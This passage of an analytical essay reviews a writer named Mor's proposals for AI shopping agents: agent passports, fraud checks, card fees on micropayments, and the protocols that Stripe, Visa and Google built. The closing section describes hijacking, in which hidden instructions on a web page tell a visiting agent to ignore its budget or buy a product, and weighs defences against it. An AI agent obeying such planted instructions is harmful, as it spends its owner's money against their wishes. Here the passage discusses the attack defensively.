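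One weakness is that the passport in the story shows sellers Sarah's spending limit. An airline that knows she will pay up to $900 has little reason to offer her a seat for $700. Mor argues elsewhere in the essay that agents should share as little as possible, for example a shirt size but not the customer's exact measurements. The passport could follow the same rule by confirming that a price is within the limit without disclosing the limit.

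### Fraud checks when the buyer is software

Mor's experience at Stripe matters most in *Rewiring the Internet*. He explains that fraud detection systems measure typing speed, mouse movements and time spent on the checkout page. A person usually hesitates or corrects a mistake, while a thief's program may fill in the form at once. But an honest customer's agent may be just as fast, so these signals no longer distinguish the agent from the thief's program. Mor concludes that payment companies should instead check whether the agent is legitimate, what its owner has allowed and how it reached its decision.

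He is probably right about typing and mouse movements, but he goes too far in treating most existing checks as unsuitable. The security code on a card, for example, shows that the buyer has the card's details, whether the buyer is a person or a program. Payment companies can also look for patterns across many purchases. Web Directions' *Stripe’s Payments Foundation Model* summarises a podcast in which Emily Glassberg Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, described a model trained on Stripe's payments. The model raised detection of card testing, in which thieves try out stolen card numbers, from 59% to 97%. This shows how much a company can learn from the payments themselves, though not that the model can judge purchases by agents.

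AI has also created a kind of fraud that Mor doesn't discuss. Sands told Axios (2026) that free trials and fake accounts are a greater risk for AI companies than for older software firms, because running a model for each user costs money. Someone who opens a hundred trial accounts can run up a large computing bill without using a stolen card. Every's *Transcript* of an interview with Sands has a section titled "Compute theft is the new payment fraud" and another on how Stripe extended its checks from the checkout to the whole customer relationship.

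Mor's proposals for payments have three main parts:

- An "agent wallet" would limit what the agent can spend by shop and by type of purchase, and would ask the owner to confirm larger amounts.
- Each payment would carry cryptographic proof that the owner had allowed that type of purchase.
- It would also carry a record of the agent's reasons, the owner's preferences it had followed and its confidence in the decision.

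Mor's example spending limits are $200 for groceries and $50 for entertainment. Suppose an agent is planning a children's party with those limits. It could order $60 of food on its own, but the wallet would block a $180 booking for a magician until the parent agreed. This check doesn't depend on whether the magician is a good choice, so it would work even with a fairly unreliable agent.

The record of reasons is harder to trust because the agent writes it. An agent that misunderstood the request might record a sensible explanation for the wrong purchase. Mor also suggests a "stop and reflect" step, in which the agent compares an order with the owner's wishes before paying, for instance by checking that an airline seat is by the window. This could catch careless errors, but an agent that misunderstood the request may repeat the mistake when it checks.

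### The cost of small purchases

Agents might make many tiny purchases, such as paying a few cents for one article or database search. Card fees make this impractical. Mor gives the example of Stripe's standard fee, which is 2.9% plus 30 cents per payment.

| Purchase | Fee | Fee as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $3.20 | 3.2% |
| $1 | 33 cents | 33% |
| 10 cents | 30 cents | About 300% |

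The fixed 30-cent fee causes nearly all of the problem. If an agent made a hundred 10-cent purchases separately, the fees would come to $30.29 on $10 of goods. A seller that added them up and charged $10 once would pay only 59 cents. Combining purchases is easy when they are all from the same seller. With many sellers, a company in the middle would have to hold the buyer's money and settle with each of them later.

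Mor preferred stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. He thought agents could use them to pay each other without the cost of the card networks. Stripe was buying Bridge, a company that handles stablecoin payments, at the time.

Stripe has kept investing in this area, though not only as a replacement for cards. Fortune reported in March 2026 that Visa would expand its card partnership with Bridge to more than 100 countries. A card that draws on stablecoins still uses Visa's network, so it doesn't by itself remove the fees Mor wanted to avoid. The speakers listed for Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote* in 2026 included the technology chief of Tempo, a payments blockchain that Stripe helped start. Tempo is closer to Mor's idea, but this doesn't show that agents now commonly make 10-cent purchases.

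### What companies built in 2025 and 2026

The closest system to Mor's agent wallet is the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which Stripe developed with OpenAI for shopping in ChatGPT. Latent Space, which interviewed Sands, describes its main parts. Shops publish their products, prices and stock in a form that agents can read. When the customer buys something, the shop receives a payment token instead of the card number, along with a score for the risk that the buyer is a bad bot. The customer's card details can stay in Link, Stripe's wallet, which has more than 200 million users.

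Each token works at only one business, so a thief who steals a token meant for a bookshop can't use it at an electronics shop. Stripe's tokens can also have a maximum amount and an expiry date, similar to the limits Mor wanted. The risk score partly answers his question about how to tell good agents from bad ones.

There are two clear differences. Latent Space's outline of ACP includes no record of the agent's reasons. Mor expected the "Buy" button to fade into the background, but customers still had to confirm each order when OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in ChatGPT in September 2025.

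Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, is closer to Mor's agent passport. An agent signs its requests to a shop's website with a cryptographic key, and the shop uses the signature to tell an approved agent from an ordinary bot. Sacra's *Agent Identity as a Web Primitive* describes a similar project called Web Bot Auth. Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers for agents, is using this kind of identity so that sites can let its agents in with fewer CAPTCHAs. These signatures mainly show which agent is visiting, while Mor's passport would also have shown any website what the owner allowed the agent to do.

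Google came closest to Mor's proof of permission with its Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025. The customer signs a digital "mandate" that sets out what the agent may buy, and the companies involved can check it afterwards. The protocol's name is almost the same as the one Mor had used for his own proposal, but it is an obvious choice, and there is no sign that Google took it from him.

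Smaller companies have tried the passport idea too. A product called AgentPassport gives agents a credential to present when they use a company's API. According to Savard, in *AgentPassport*, the company gets back the agent's identity, permissions and a trust score, and the agent's operator can cancel the passport immediately. Nothing in the announcement connects it with Mor. Beeble's *The Human Passport for Bots* (2026) explains that World ID's Agent Kit links agents to a verified human. It is meant to stop one person from posing as many, which is a separate problem from limiting what an agent can buy.

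The universal standard that Mor hoped for has not appeared. Unmitigated Risk's *Agents, Not Browsers* names two early protocols: the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to tools and data, and Agent-to-Agent (A2A), which partly overlaps with Mor's AACP. In September 2025, a talk published by W3C, the web's main standards body, still described agent protocols as "evolving fast and competing". Google added another in January 2026, the Universal Commerce Protocol, with Walmart, Target, Shopify and more than 20 other partners, according to AI Productivity. A shop may therefore have to support several protocols to reach every customer's agent.

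That would be hardest for small shops. Mor expected new services, which he called "the Shopify of the agent era", to help them. Shopify's part in Google's protocol suggests that Shopify itself may do much of this work. He had urged startup founders to build the new infrastructure, but large companies have supplied most of the best-known payment systems so far.

There is no evidence that Mor's essays influenced any of them. Stripe, his former employer, had already released a toolkit that lets AI models spend money. DeepLearning.AI's *AI Agents* covered the toolkit, and Mor mentions it in *Rewiring the Internet*, so he was partly describing a direction Stripe had already taken.

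### Hijacked agents and mistaken purchases

Mor acknowledges that criminals could turn an agent against its owner. A web page might contain hidden instructions for a visiting agent to ignore its budget or buy a particular product. A criminal might also copy an agent's credentials to impersonate it. Mor proposes countering impersonation by checking the agent's cryptographic identity and continuing to monitor its behaviour. For hijacking, he offers only "robust safeguards and continuous monitoring", without specifying the safeguards.

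A passport does little against hijacking, because a hijacked agent still has a genuine passport with a valid signature, and its owner did give permission. Spending limits are more useful, since they cap the loss whatever instructions the agent follows. Mor suggests a limit of $100 at trusted shops and less at unfamiliar ones. A token restricted to a single business also helps, unless the hidden instructions cause the agent to request one for the criminal's shop, in which case the customer's confirmation may be the last protection.

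An honest mistake raises the question of who should pay. *Rewiring the Internet* opens with an agent ordering a birthday cake from a bakery after checking that it is nut-free. If the cake turned out to contain nuts, the mother might have forgotten to mention the allergy, the agent might have ignored her instruction, or the bakery might have described the cake wrongly. The payment would look the same in all three cases, with a valid passport and a price within the limit.

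Mor's record of the agent's actions could help to show which of these happened. He says agent wallets could submit such evidence in disputes, but never says whether the customer, the agent's maker, the shop or the bank should bear the loss. Payment companies were still working on this a year later. In *Inside agentic commerce*, three Mastercard executives (Reiskind, McWaters and Vale, 2026) listed accountability among the challenges the industry was tackling, along with preventing fraud and establishing what the customer intended.
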